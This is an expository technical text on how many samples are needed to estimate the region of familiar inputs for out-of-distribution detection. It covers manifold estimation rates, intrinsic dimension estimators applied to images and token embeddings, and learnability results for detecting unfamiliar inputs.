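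Estimating a smoother surface can take fewer samples. Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, fit curved patches to surfaces with k well-behaved derivatives and obtain an error rate of n^(−k/d), which again does not depend on D. With d = 30, halving the error takes 181 times as many samples when k = 4, compared with 32,768 times as many when k = 2. But their theory assumes that k and d are known, and it is hard to see how an engineer would establish that photographs of pets lie on a surface with four well-behaved derivatives.

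The estimate converges more slowly when the support has an edge, because patches near the edge extend past it and only nearby samples show where it is. Consider a small curved box at the edge, h wide in the d − 1 directions along it and h² deep. Its volume is about h^(d+1), so every such box contains a sample once n·h^(d+1) is about 1, apart from a logarithmic factor. This locates the edge to within h², or n^(−2/(d+1)). In one dimension, this is the familiar 1/n error for the endpoints of an interval. Genovese and colleagues point out that wrapping the interval into a circle removes the endpoints and improves the rate to 1/n².

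### What the rates cost

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the images filled a region of that dimension with a rough boundary, halving the error would take about 10^925 times as many images. If they lay on a smooth surface of dimension 10 without a rim, it would take 32 times as many, or 1.6 million instead of the 50,000 in the training set. On such a surface of dimension 30, it would take 1.6 billion, so a low intrinsic dimension greatly reduces the number of images needed but can still leave the estimate impractical.

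Doubling the sample therefore reduces the error by only 13% when d = 10 and by less than 5% when d = 30.

These figures also assume that the sample is large enough for the rate to apply. The lower bound of Aamari and colleagues depends on f_min·τ^d·n, where f_min is the lowest density on the surface. This is roughly the number of samples we expect in a sparse patch about as wide as the reach. While it is below 1, the worst-case error stays on the scale of the reach, and adding samples may not visibly reduce it. In high dimensions, this quantity could stay below 1 even after an engineer has collected a great deal of data.

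These are worst-case rates. They describe the hardest surface in a class, and a particular dataset may lie on an easier one that needs fewer samples.

### What the rates assume

The samples must be independent. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is much smaller.

The density must also stay above some positive f_min everywhere on the surface. If night-time photographs make up 1% of the data, the error on that part of the surface is about the same as with a sample a hundredth of the size. When d = 10, that error is 2.5 times as large as the full sample would give. The camera fault that affects one input in a million is an extreme case of the same problem.

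The third assumption is a lower bound on the reach. Aamari and Levrard prove that without one, estimating the surface's direction at a point can fail at any sample size. On a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is perpendicular, the worst-case expected error is at least one half, however smooth the surface is locally. This is because two sheets may pass so close together that no method can tell which one a nearby sample belongs to. The sample can't fully confirm this assumption or the previous one, because it may have missed a rare patch or a place where two sheets nearly touch.

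Finally, the method of Aamari and colleagues keeps its rate only if the noise is much smaller than the target error. They expect it to fail with more noise because it builds its patches directly on the data points.

### Noise

The effect of noise depends on its kind. Genovese and colleagues first consider clutter, in which some samples lie on the surface and the rest are spread evenly over a box around it. The rate remains n^(−2/d). Clutter rarely falls inside a slab that is thin in all the directions perpendicular to the surface, so a slab aligned with the true surface contains far more samples than a misplaced one. Their estimator is the surface whose emptiest slab contains the most samples. They use it to establish the rate and do not offer it as a practical method.

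*Minimax Manifold Estimation* assumes that noise moves each sample perpendicular to the surface, by a bounded distance smaller than the reach. The samples then fill a D-dimensional tube, but the best possible rate, n^(−2/(d+2)), still does not depend on D. At this rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples for d = 10 and 65,536 times as many for d = 30. Genovese and colleagues suggest a simple estimator for use in practice that does not require knowing d, but they guarantee only a rate of n^(−1/D) for it.

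Gaussian noise, which can push samples any distance in any direction, is much worse. Genovese and colleagues show that the error can't fall faster than about 1/log n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore requires at least squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 to a million, and halving it again would take at least a trillion samples.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ weakens details of width γ by a factor of about exp(−σ²/(2γ²)). Random variation in a sample of size n is about 1/√n, which hides any weaker detail. Setting the two equal gives the smallest recoverable width, γ = σ/√(log n), which is 0.27σ for a million samples and 0.19σ for a trillion. The method of Genovese and colleagues undoes the blur mathematically and achieves an error close to 1/√(log n), well above their lower bound.

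Their method requires knowing the noise distribution. Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2023), in *Support and distribution inference from noisy data*, prove that one can recover the support without that knowledge, for broad classes of supports. The noise must be independent of the signal, and the coordinates must split into two blocks whose noise is independent. The error then falls roughly like 1/(log n)^κ, where κ is 1 if the support is bounded and approaches 1/2 as the signal's tails approach those of a Gaussian. For bounded supports, this nearly matches the lower bound of 1/log n. Their aim is theoretical, and they do not propose an easily computed procedure. Because extra data compensates for noise so slowly, it is better to reduce a detector's noise at the camera if possible.

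### Adding a tolerance

Even if the estimate of the surface is perfect, the trusted region has to include all points within some tolerance of it. A surface with d < D has zero volume, so the slightest noise will almost certainly move an input off it, and a detector that accepted only points on the surface would flag nearly every input.

The tolerance must cover both the estimation error and the noise, and the distance that noise moves an image grows with √D. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each pixel. In a photograph with 40,000 pixels, the noise moves the image by about 0.01·√40,000 = 2. This distance varies by only about 0.007 from one photograph to the next, so practically all of the noisy photographs of the china dog lie about 2 away from the ideal curve, and a tolerance of 1 would reject them.

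The tolerance should also stay below the reach. For data on a circle, the reach is the radius, so a larger tolerance could admit the circle's centre to the region.

Balls around the samples have a coarse built-in tolerance, because a radius large enough to close the gaps along the surface also makes the balls extend equally far away from it. For the 1,000 samples on the circle, the radius has to be about 0.024, while flat patches need a tolerance of only 0.0003 if there is no noise.

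### A trust score that adapts to intrinsic dimension

Some methods benefit from low intrinsic dimension without anyone having to know d or fit a surface. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first discard a fraction α of each class's training examples, namely those in the sparsest places. For a new input x, they then compute

trust score = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

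A high score means that x is much closer to examples of the predicted class than to any others.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the remaining examples represent each class's dense region. For data that fills all D dimensions, the Hausdorff error includes a term n^(−1/(2D)). If the data lies on a d-dimensional surface, the term becomes n^(−1/(2d)) with the same procedure. This holds even if a fraction of the data smaller than α is full-dimensional background noise, because the first step filters out enough of it. The bound is still weak, because halving the term takes 4^d times as many samples, or about a million times as many for d = 10.

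With enough data and well-separated classes, a high trust score implies that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for every input. The label can still be wrong, since some inputs are ambiguous. The score is also not designed to detect inputs that belong to neither class, such as an aeroplane. An input at distance 5 from the dogs and 10 from the cats has a trust score of 2, and so does an aeroplane at distances 50 and 100.

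On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. On images of digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects, Jiang and colleagues found little or no improvement, even when they measured distances between network activations reduced to 20 dimensions. The bound gives little reason to expect better, since 4^20 is about a trillion, but it does not prove that dimension caused this result.

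### Why new inputs fall outside the convex hull

Not every estimator needs fewer samples when the intrinsic dimension is low. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction at a point inside the convex hull of the training data. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions with realistic amounts of data.

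The number of samples the hull needs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it can bend through thousands of directions, and the number of samples needed for the hull to contain new points then grows exponentially with the number of directions. Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial one-dimensional curve. The hull fails even in two dimensions when the data lie on a circle, because a new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. If the photographs of the china dog formed a circle, a detector based on their hull would accept the double exposure and reject every new genuine photograph.

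For real images, the researchers randomly selected a few activations from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 10 activations, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. This exponential growth in the number of samples needed has an older theoretical basis. As *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) recounts, Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved that the volume of the hull of random corners of a cube changes abruptly once the number of corners reaches a level exponential in the dimension.

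Bonnasse-Gahot (2022, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*) accepts these facts but disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, on the 128 activations of a classifier's last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

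However, compression alone can make points appear to lie inside the hull of other points. Balestriero and colleagues used eight common techniques to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in the resulting pictures many appeared to lie among them. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check makes his compression more credible than a two-dimensional picture, but it only ensures that the compressed data preserves what the classifier uses.

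He also found that closeness to the training points predicted accuracy better than membership of the hull did, which matters more for building a detector. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) similarly reports that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull, but much closer to it than comparable random data would. A detector can use such distances even where hull membership is uninformative.

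### What more reference data cannot reduce

All of these rates concern the reference region. Deployment inputs may come from a different distribution, and a result on diffusion models separates the two problems neatly. A diffusion model generates data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, study how well such a model, learned from n reference samples, can match a deployment distribution that has moved. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance ε, roughly how far the probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For reference data on a flat d-dimensional subspace with d at least 2, the smallest achievable worst-case error is proportional to

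1/(n·t^(d/2)) + ε²/t,

where t is the small amount of noise left when generation stops.

The first term comes from learning the reference distribution. It contains d where a general bound would have D, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term contains neither n nor d. For t = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and d = 4, ignoring constants, the first term falls from 1 at 10,000 samples to 0.01 at a million, while the second stays at 0.25.

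The result covers one standard noise process and flat subspaces, and Luo and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem. It also concerns generation, where the model has to match the new distribution, while a detector only has to flag a change. Their estimator does not need ε in advance, but its error grows with ε², and the size of ε cannot be inferred from the reference sample.

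## Whether real data lies near a low-dimensional surface

The photographs of the china dog lie near a curve because only the turntable moves. Photographs of pets are not set up this way, so the sample sizes that depend on d apply to them only if the manifold hypothesis holds.

### A hypothesis that can be false

If we place no limits on the surface, the manifold hypothesis is true of every finite dataset. For example, a one-dimensional curve can pass through all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but it would be extremely long and full of sharp bends, and a new image would almost certainly lie off it. To make the hypothesis testable, we have to limit the surface's size and the sharpness of its bends, and specify how close to it the data must be.

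Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan do this in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2016). They scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The user chooses a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and an error ε, which limits the average squared distance from the data to the surface. Their algorithm takes independent samples and returns one of two answers:

- Some d-dimensional surface has volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and error at most Cε.
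- No d-dimensional surface has volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and error at most ε/C.

Because the constant C is greater than 1, both statements can be true at once, in which case either answer counts as correct. The user also sets the probability of a wrong answer.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples that guarantees this is N/ε², where

N = V · (τ^(−d) + (τε)^(−d/2)).

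N is roughly the number of nearly flat patches needed to cover the surface, since a patch of width √(τε) departs from flatness by about ε. The formula does not include the ambient dimension D, and the result holds even in infinite-dimensional spaces, but d is in the exponent. With V = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 2 million samples for d = 2 and 3 × 10¹⁵ for d = 10.

Nobody can run the test as published because the paper describing it does not give the values of key constants, as Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*.

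If a surface exists and there is no noise, finding its dimension is easy in principle. Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, use the length of the shortest path that visits all n samples. On a curve, this length levels off as n increases, while on a two-dimensional surface it grows like √n. They prove that the worst-case chance of picking the wrong dimension falls faster than exponentially with n, but their bound worsens steeply as the reach shrinks, because a surface with a small reach looks more space-filling. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and a reach of 0.5, ignoring the other constants, the bound gives no guarantee until n has about 9 billion digits.

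### Estimating the dimension from neighbour distances

Researchers estimate the dimension d from the distances between neighbouring samples. These estimators return a number whether or not the data lies near a surface, so a low estimate alone does not confirm that it does.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) estimates the dimension of data from how the number of samples inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of samples if the data forms a curve, and multiplies it by 2^d if the data forms a d-dimensional surface.

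1. For a sample x, find the distances T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ T_k to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Assume that the density is constant within T_k of x. The number of samples within a distance t then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean proportional to t^d.
3. Choose the d that makes the observed distances most probable, which is d̂(x) = (k − 1) / Σⱼ ln(T_k / Tⱼ), with j running from 1 to k − 1.
4. Average over all samples. Later users mostly average 1/d̂(x) and invert the result.

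Suppose the five nearest neighbours of x are at distances 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. The four logarithms are 0.693, 0.357, 0.163 and 0.051, which sum to 1.264, so d̂(x) = 4/1.264 = 3.2. Levina and Bickel note that replacing k − 1 with k − 2 removes a bias, which gives 2.4. The standard deviation of this corrected estimate is about d/√(k − 3), or 71% of d when k = 5, so an estimate from one sample is very imprecise and the averaging is essential.

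Only ratios of distances enter the formula, so enlarging every photograph by the same factor does not change the estimate.

One of Levina and Bickel's own tests closely resembles the china dog example. They used 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path and estimated a dimension of 3.1. By the definition used here, that looks too high, because the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. They considered the estimate reasonable because representing the different poses takes several basis images, but the number of basis images reflects how many directions the curve bends through, not its intrinsic dimension.

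A second estimator, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) describes the reason for this choice: the smaller the neighbourhood, the less an uneven density matters. For each sample, we compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the second-nearest distance to the nearest. As *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) sets out, μ has the density d·μ^(−d−1) if the samples are locally uniform. The share of samples with a ratio above μ is then μ^(−d), and therefore

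d = −ln(1 − P(μ)) / ln μ,

where P(μ) is the share with a ratio of at most μ. We sort the ratios, plot −ln(1 − P) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut, d = ln 2 / ln(median μ). For the ratios 1.05, 1.15, 1.26, 1.50 and 2.00, the median is 1.26 and the shortcut gives 3.0. The line fit gives 3.9 after excluding the largest ratio, where 1 − P is zero. Five samples are too few for a reliable estimate.

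The shortcut also shows why high dimensions are hard to measure. The median ratio is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.023 for d = 30, so a small distortion in the distances is enough to change the estimate from one dimension to the other.

### Noise and scale

Sensor noise distorts the shortest distances most. With the noise assumed earlier for the china dog, two photographs taken at the same angle are about 2.8 apart. When the turntable positions are close enough that neighbouring photographs would differ by less than this without noise, the shortest distances come mostly from noise, and the estimated dimension rises far above 1.

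Adding reference data can raise the estimated dimension. Levina and Bickel drew strongly correlated points in five dimensions and found that 100 of them looked like a line, while 2,000 filled out the space around it. The dimension depends on the scale at which we measure it, so an engineer should use a scale similar to the detector's tolerance. Structure that is visible only at a scale of 0.1 makes little difference to a detector with a tolerance of 3.

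*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) makes the scale adjustable by using ratios of distances to farther neighbours, such as the distance to the fourth neighbour divided by the distance to the second. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) builds such ratios into another estimator and tests it on 24 artificial surfaces. With noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours, the average error fell from 27.7% to 17.6%.

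### Estimates for images

The best-known measurements are in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which applied the Levina–Bickel method to seven image collections. ImageNet images have 150,528 pixel values each, but their estimated dimension was between 26 and 43, depending on the number of nearest neighbors used, k.

They also ran three other estimators on four of the collections. Two of these are GeoMLE, a variant of the Levina–Bickel method that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density, and a graph method that measures distances along chains of neighbours.

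| Estimator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel, k = 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Levina–Bickel, k = 20 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distances | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

These dimension estimates are all far below 3,072, but those for CIFAR-10 range from 7 to 96. Even the choice of k greatly affects the estimate. On a smooth surface without a boundary, halving the error of the estimated region takes about 90 times as many images if d = 13 and about 8,200 times as many if d = 26.

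Pope and colleagues preferred the Levina–Bickel method because it did best on images whose dimension they could control. They made these images with a generator, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed most of the numbers at zero. The dimension of the resulting images can't exceed how many numbers are left free. With ten free numbers, the estimates for generated pictures of one dog breed settled near 10.

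With more free numbers, the estimate levelled off near 30. For 10,000 generated images and k = 20, it was 19 with 16 free numbers, 28 with 32, 32 with 64 and 31 with all 128. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues added noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which raises the true dimension to at least 256. At k = 5, the estimate rose only from 21 to 28. The true dimension can therefore be in the hundreds when the estimate is in the twenties, at least if the extra directions account for little of the variation.

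Levina and Bickel warned that all dimension estimators underestimate when the true dimension is high. The formula needs many samples inside a small ball, but even the nearest neighbours are then far away. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the gap between the estimated and true dimension grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Researchers therefore often treat their estimates as lower bounds.

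The measurements still support the claim that d matters more than D. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds. The classifiers needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy when the pictures had more free numbers (a higher d), but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side (a higher D) made little difference.

An engineer who underestimates d collects too few samples, and any flat patches fitted to the data have too few directions. Genuine variation in the missing directions then counts as distance from the surface. Widening the tolerance until 95% of held-back images pass also extends the region in directions in which genuine images never vary.

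### Contrast and uneven bending

More recent work has found errors in dimension estimates that are unrelated to the number of samples. Huang and colleagues generated data of dimension 70 in a 100-dimensional space and varied the overall size of each point, much as contrast varies between photographs. This leaves the dimension unchanged, yet DANCo, an estimator that combines distances with the angles between neighbours, put it at 22.8. When they divided each point by its known size, the estimate rose to 71.9. This suggests normalising the contrast of photographs before estimating their dimension.

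Das, Iosue and Albert (2025), in *HomID*, tested six estimators on surfaces of known dimension that look the same from every point but bend more in some directions than in others. Averaged over five families of surfaces, the error was 12% for TwoNN, 19% for the Levina–Bickel method and 75% for an older method that counts pairs of nearby points. DANCo's error was 13% to 19% on four families and 547% on the fifth. On all but one family, the estimators almost always did worse than on spheres with the same d and D.

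This probably happens because straight-line distances cut across bends. Samples along a sharply bending direction look closer than they are, which biases the set of nearest neighbours towards that direction. Das and colleagues do not claim that this fully explains the errors. If this explanation is right, it also matters for regions made of flat patches. A patch departs from the surface fastest in the direction where the surface bends most, so a single tolerance may be too tight in that direction and looser than necessary in the others.

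### Several surfaces instead of one

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) doubt that image data has a single dimension, since describing a handwritten 8 should take more numbers than describing a 1. They propose that images lie on several separate manifolds whose dimensions can differ.

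Brown and colleagues tested whether the surfaces are separate by using a limitation of generators. A continuous network fed with ordinary random noise can only produce a connected set of images, so it has to place some images in any gap between classes. They trained one generator on all the handwritten digits and compared it with ten generators trained on one digit each, using the same total computation. On a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, the separate generators scored 13.5 and the single one 19.1. Splitting the data at random instead of by digit made the score worse, at 23.7, so the additional parameters do not explain the improvement. On CIFAR-100 the single generator scored better, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

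This evidence is indirect, because separate generators could also do better if narrow, rarely occupied bridges connected the classes. Whether such bridges exist hardly matters for detection, since a region that holds 95% of the probability would probably leave them out.

Brown and colleagues then applied the Levina–Bickel method to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in all six collections except house numbers.

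An artificial case shows what happens when someone ignores this. They generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all 120 of a generator's inputs free and another 64,000 with only one free. The estimated dimensions were 22 and 3. For the combined data the estimate was 5, which describes neither group. (Averaging the inverses of 22 and 3 and inverting the result gives 5.3.)

Flat patches with five directions would miss most of the variation in the first group, so a detector would flag many genuine pictures. In the second group, the patches would have at least two directions too many, so the detector would accept pictures that lie off the surface.

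Using balls around the samples doesn't require choosing d, but no single radius suits both surfaces. If both have a size of about 1, the gaps between 64,000 samples are about 64,000^(−1/22) = 0.60 wide on the 22-dimensional surface and 64,000^(−1/3) = 0.025 wide on the 3-dimensional one. Balls of radius 0.60 extend 24 times as far beyond the 3-dimensional surface as necessary, while balls of radius 0.025 leave most of the 22-dimensional surface uncovered.

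Setting a radius for each class would help only if the dimension is constant within a class. Brown and colleagues consider it realistic that the dimension also varies within a connected piece, which their hypothesis does not cover. A radius based on the distance between neighbouring samples could adapt to this variation, but it would also grow wherever data is scarce, even if the dimension stays the same.

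### Token embeddings

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first layer assigns each token a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. Robinson and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of a model's whole vocabulary could lie on a smooth surface.

For each token, the test counts the tokens within a radius r and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the slope equals the dimension and stays constant while r is small compared with the reach. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

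They also tested the weaker hypothesis that the data form a fibre bundle, which allows for additional small-scale variation such as noise. In a long, narrow strip, for example, the slope is 2 for small radii and 1 for radii larger than the width. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as the radius r grows but can't rise, so a significant rise rejects it too.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
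|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The rejection counts are less impressive than they look. Without a correction for multiple testing, about 50 of GPT2's tokens and 32 of Mistral7B's would fail by chance at a significance level of 0.001. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values include this correction, but the manifold rejections are close to these chance levels in all four models.

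The smallest p-values, which range from 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, are stronger evidence because they stay below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens. One genuine failure is enough to rule out a manifold, which has to be smooth at every point. But the result depends on the reach, which the researchers set by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A surface that bends more sharply than they assumed could also produce the rejections.

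Robinson and colleagues describe some of the irregular tokens as apparent cusps, where the space comes to a sharp point, or pinch points, where it narrows to a point between two wider parts. The reach is zero at these points, and the tolerance should stay below the reach, so no fixed tolerance is safe there. A flat patch fitted at a cusp also extends past the tip, where there is no data.

### Dimension inside a network

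The vocabulary is a known list, so a detector does not need to estimate which single tokens can occur. It is more likely to use activations from a later layer, whose dimension researchers have also measured. In most of these studies, the estimated dimension rises over the early layers and falls towards the output.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension can't rise. Almost every layer in common use is a Lipschitz function, meaning it increases the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can flatten a surface into fewer dimensions but can't add any. This also holds for a union of surfaces. The rising estimates therefore can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

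The conflict is starker for language models, because the set of all finite token sequences is countable and its representations therefore have a true dimension of zero in every layer. Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found that dimension estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts. The distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the directions of the feature space.

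The theorem concerns infinitely small balls, while an estimator works at the scale of the distances between neighboring samples. Consider a strip that is 1 long and 0.001 wide. Its dimension is 2, but a few hundred samples from it look like a line. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the estimate rises from about 1 to about 2, though the dimension is still 2. Each estimate fairly describes the strip at the scale of the samples, and a detector with a tolerance of 0.05 could treat the original strip as a line.

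The reverse case is more dangerous for a detector. A later layer may shrink the width again, so the estimated dimension returns to 1. An engineer who chooses that layer for its low estimate gets a region that is easy to learn from few samples. But an unfamiliar input that differed from the reference sample only across the width is almost indistinguishable from a familiar one at that layer, so the detector will accept it.

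## What must be assumed before unfamiliar inputs can be detected

A detector learns from a reference sample that contains only familiar inputs, but its error rate also depends on where unfamiliar inputs lie. Some assumption about unfamiliar inputs is therefore unavoidable, and learning theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough.

### Risk and learnability

Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones. The learner draws samples from P and returns a rule h that accepts some inputs and flags the rest. We then judge the rule on a mixture in which a share α of the inputs comes from Q. Its risk is its error rate on that mixture:

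R(h) = (1 − α) · P(h flags x) + α · Q(h accepts x).

If a fraction α of the inputs are unfamiliar, accepting every input has a risk of α, and flagging every input has a risk of 1 − α. When a tenth of the inputs are unfamiliar, by this measure a detector is worth having only if its risk is below 0.10.

The learner doesn't know which pair (P, Q) it faces, only that the pair belongs to some class, such as all pairs with disjoint supports. A guarantee has to cover the whole class. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Detection is uniformly learnable if we can say in advance how many samples are enough for every pair in the class. In symbols, there is a function N(ε, δ) and a learner that uses at most N(ε, δ) samples and returns a rule h with

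R(h) ≤ R* + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every (P, Q) in the class,

where R* is the lowest risk that any available rule can reach. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if a learner can meet the same inequality by drawing samples until it has enough. It must stop eventually, but the number it needs can depend on P and may have no upper limit across the class.

Both definitions of learnability compare the detector with the best possible rule, so a detector can satisfy them and still perform poorly. For example, if P and Q are identical and we know that α is 0.1, accepting every input is optimal, so detection counts as learnable with a risk of 0.10.

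### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that detection is not uniformly learnable in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They require the detector to work for every proportion α of unfamiliar inputs, since engineers rarely know this proportion in advance.

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2] and unfamiliar ones over [1, 3]. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. Accepting inputs in that range adds α/2 to the risk, and flagging them adds (1 − α)/2. The lowest possible risk therefore rises from zero at α = 0 to 0.25 at α = 0.5, then falls back to zero at α = 1. But the learner trains only on familiar inputs, so it returns the same rule whatever α is, and its expected risk is a straight line in α. If that line is near zero at both ends,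 it must also be near zero in the middle, which is impossible because no rule can do better than 0.25 there. The learner therefore cannot come close to the lowest possible risk at every α.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable unless the lowest risk forms a straight line, a requirement they call the linear condition. Some of the possible pairs (P, Q) always violate this condition, unless the available rules all flag the same inputs.

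### Why disjoint supports are not enough

If the supports of P and Q don't overlap, a rule that accepts exactly the support of P is perfect. But Fang and colleagues show that a learner can't find such a rule if it chooses from a class of rules with finite VC dimension, under two mild conditions on the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is generally finite for a neural network of fixed size.

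For detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the CIFAR-10 format alone allows about 10^7,398 of them. If we assume nothing beyond disjoint supports, any image missing from the sample might be unfamiliar, so the learner would have to see nearly every familiar image. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold doesn't help.

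Garov and Chaudhuri remove the restriction on rules and let the learner draw any number of samples. Even then, every learner has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions with disjoint supports. For α = 0.1, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of accepting every input.

Their proof hides a tiny gap among the familiar inputs:

1. Train the learner on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because it eventually stops, there is some number M of samples that it almost never exceeds.
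2. Pick a point y in the interval and cut out a gap of width w that contains it. Move the missing familiar probability to a distant point, and let every unfamiliar input equal y.
3. The M samples all miss the gap with a probability of at least 1 − Mw, which is 99.9% for 1,000 samples and a gap of one millionth. The learner then returns the same rule as it would without the gap.
4. If its expected risk never exceeds λ, it can accept y with a probability of at most about λ/α. This holds for every y, so on average the rule accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval.
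5. Without the gap, the whole interval is familiar, and the rule wrongly flags at least 1 − λ/α of it. So λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which rearranges to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

The same construction gives a slightly stronger bound if we count both kinds of error with the gap in place. If the rule accepts a share q of the interval on average, then for some y its risk is at least about αq + (1 − α)(1 − q), which is never below the smaller of α and 1 − α. With α = 0.1, in the worst case, no learner can do better than accepting everything.

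The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the class of rules has finite VC dimension and always contains a rule that nearly minimises both kinds of error. In the counterexample, each rule accepts the whole interval except one point. This class has a VC dimension of 1, and one of its rules is always perfect. No number of familiar samples can identify that rule, although a single labelled example of an unfamiliar input would.

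In each of these hard cases, there is some distance between y and the nearest familiar input. The learner fails because it isn't given that distance.

### Which further assumptions help

Garov and Chaudhuri derive most of their positive results from one cautious procedure. The learner considers every pair in the class that could have produced its samples, and accepts an input only if the input lies outside the unfamiliar support of every such pair. The procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input. If we assume only that the supports are disjoint, it accepts nothing except the samples themselves, but each further assumption lets it accept more.

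| Assumed in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Known gap between the supports | Yes | If the familiar region is bounded |
| Smooth density, familiar or unfamiliar | Yes | If the familiar region is bounded |
| Convex familiar support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Convex familiar support and a familiar density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

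#### A known gap

Suppose we know that every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from the familiar support. (This τ is unrelated to the reach of a surface.) The procedure then accepts the union of balls of radius τ around the samples, which contains no unfamiliar inputs. It may wrongly flag familiar inputs outside the balls, but more samples reduce these false alarms.

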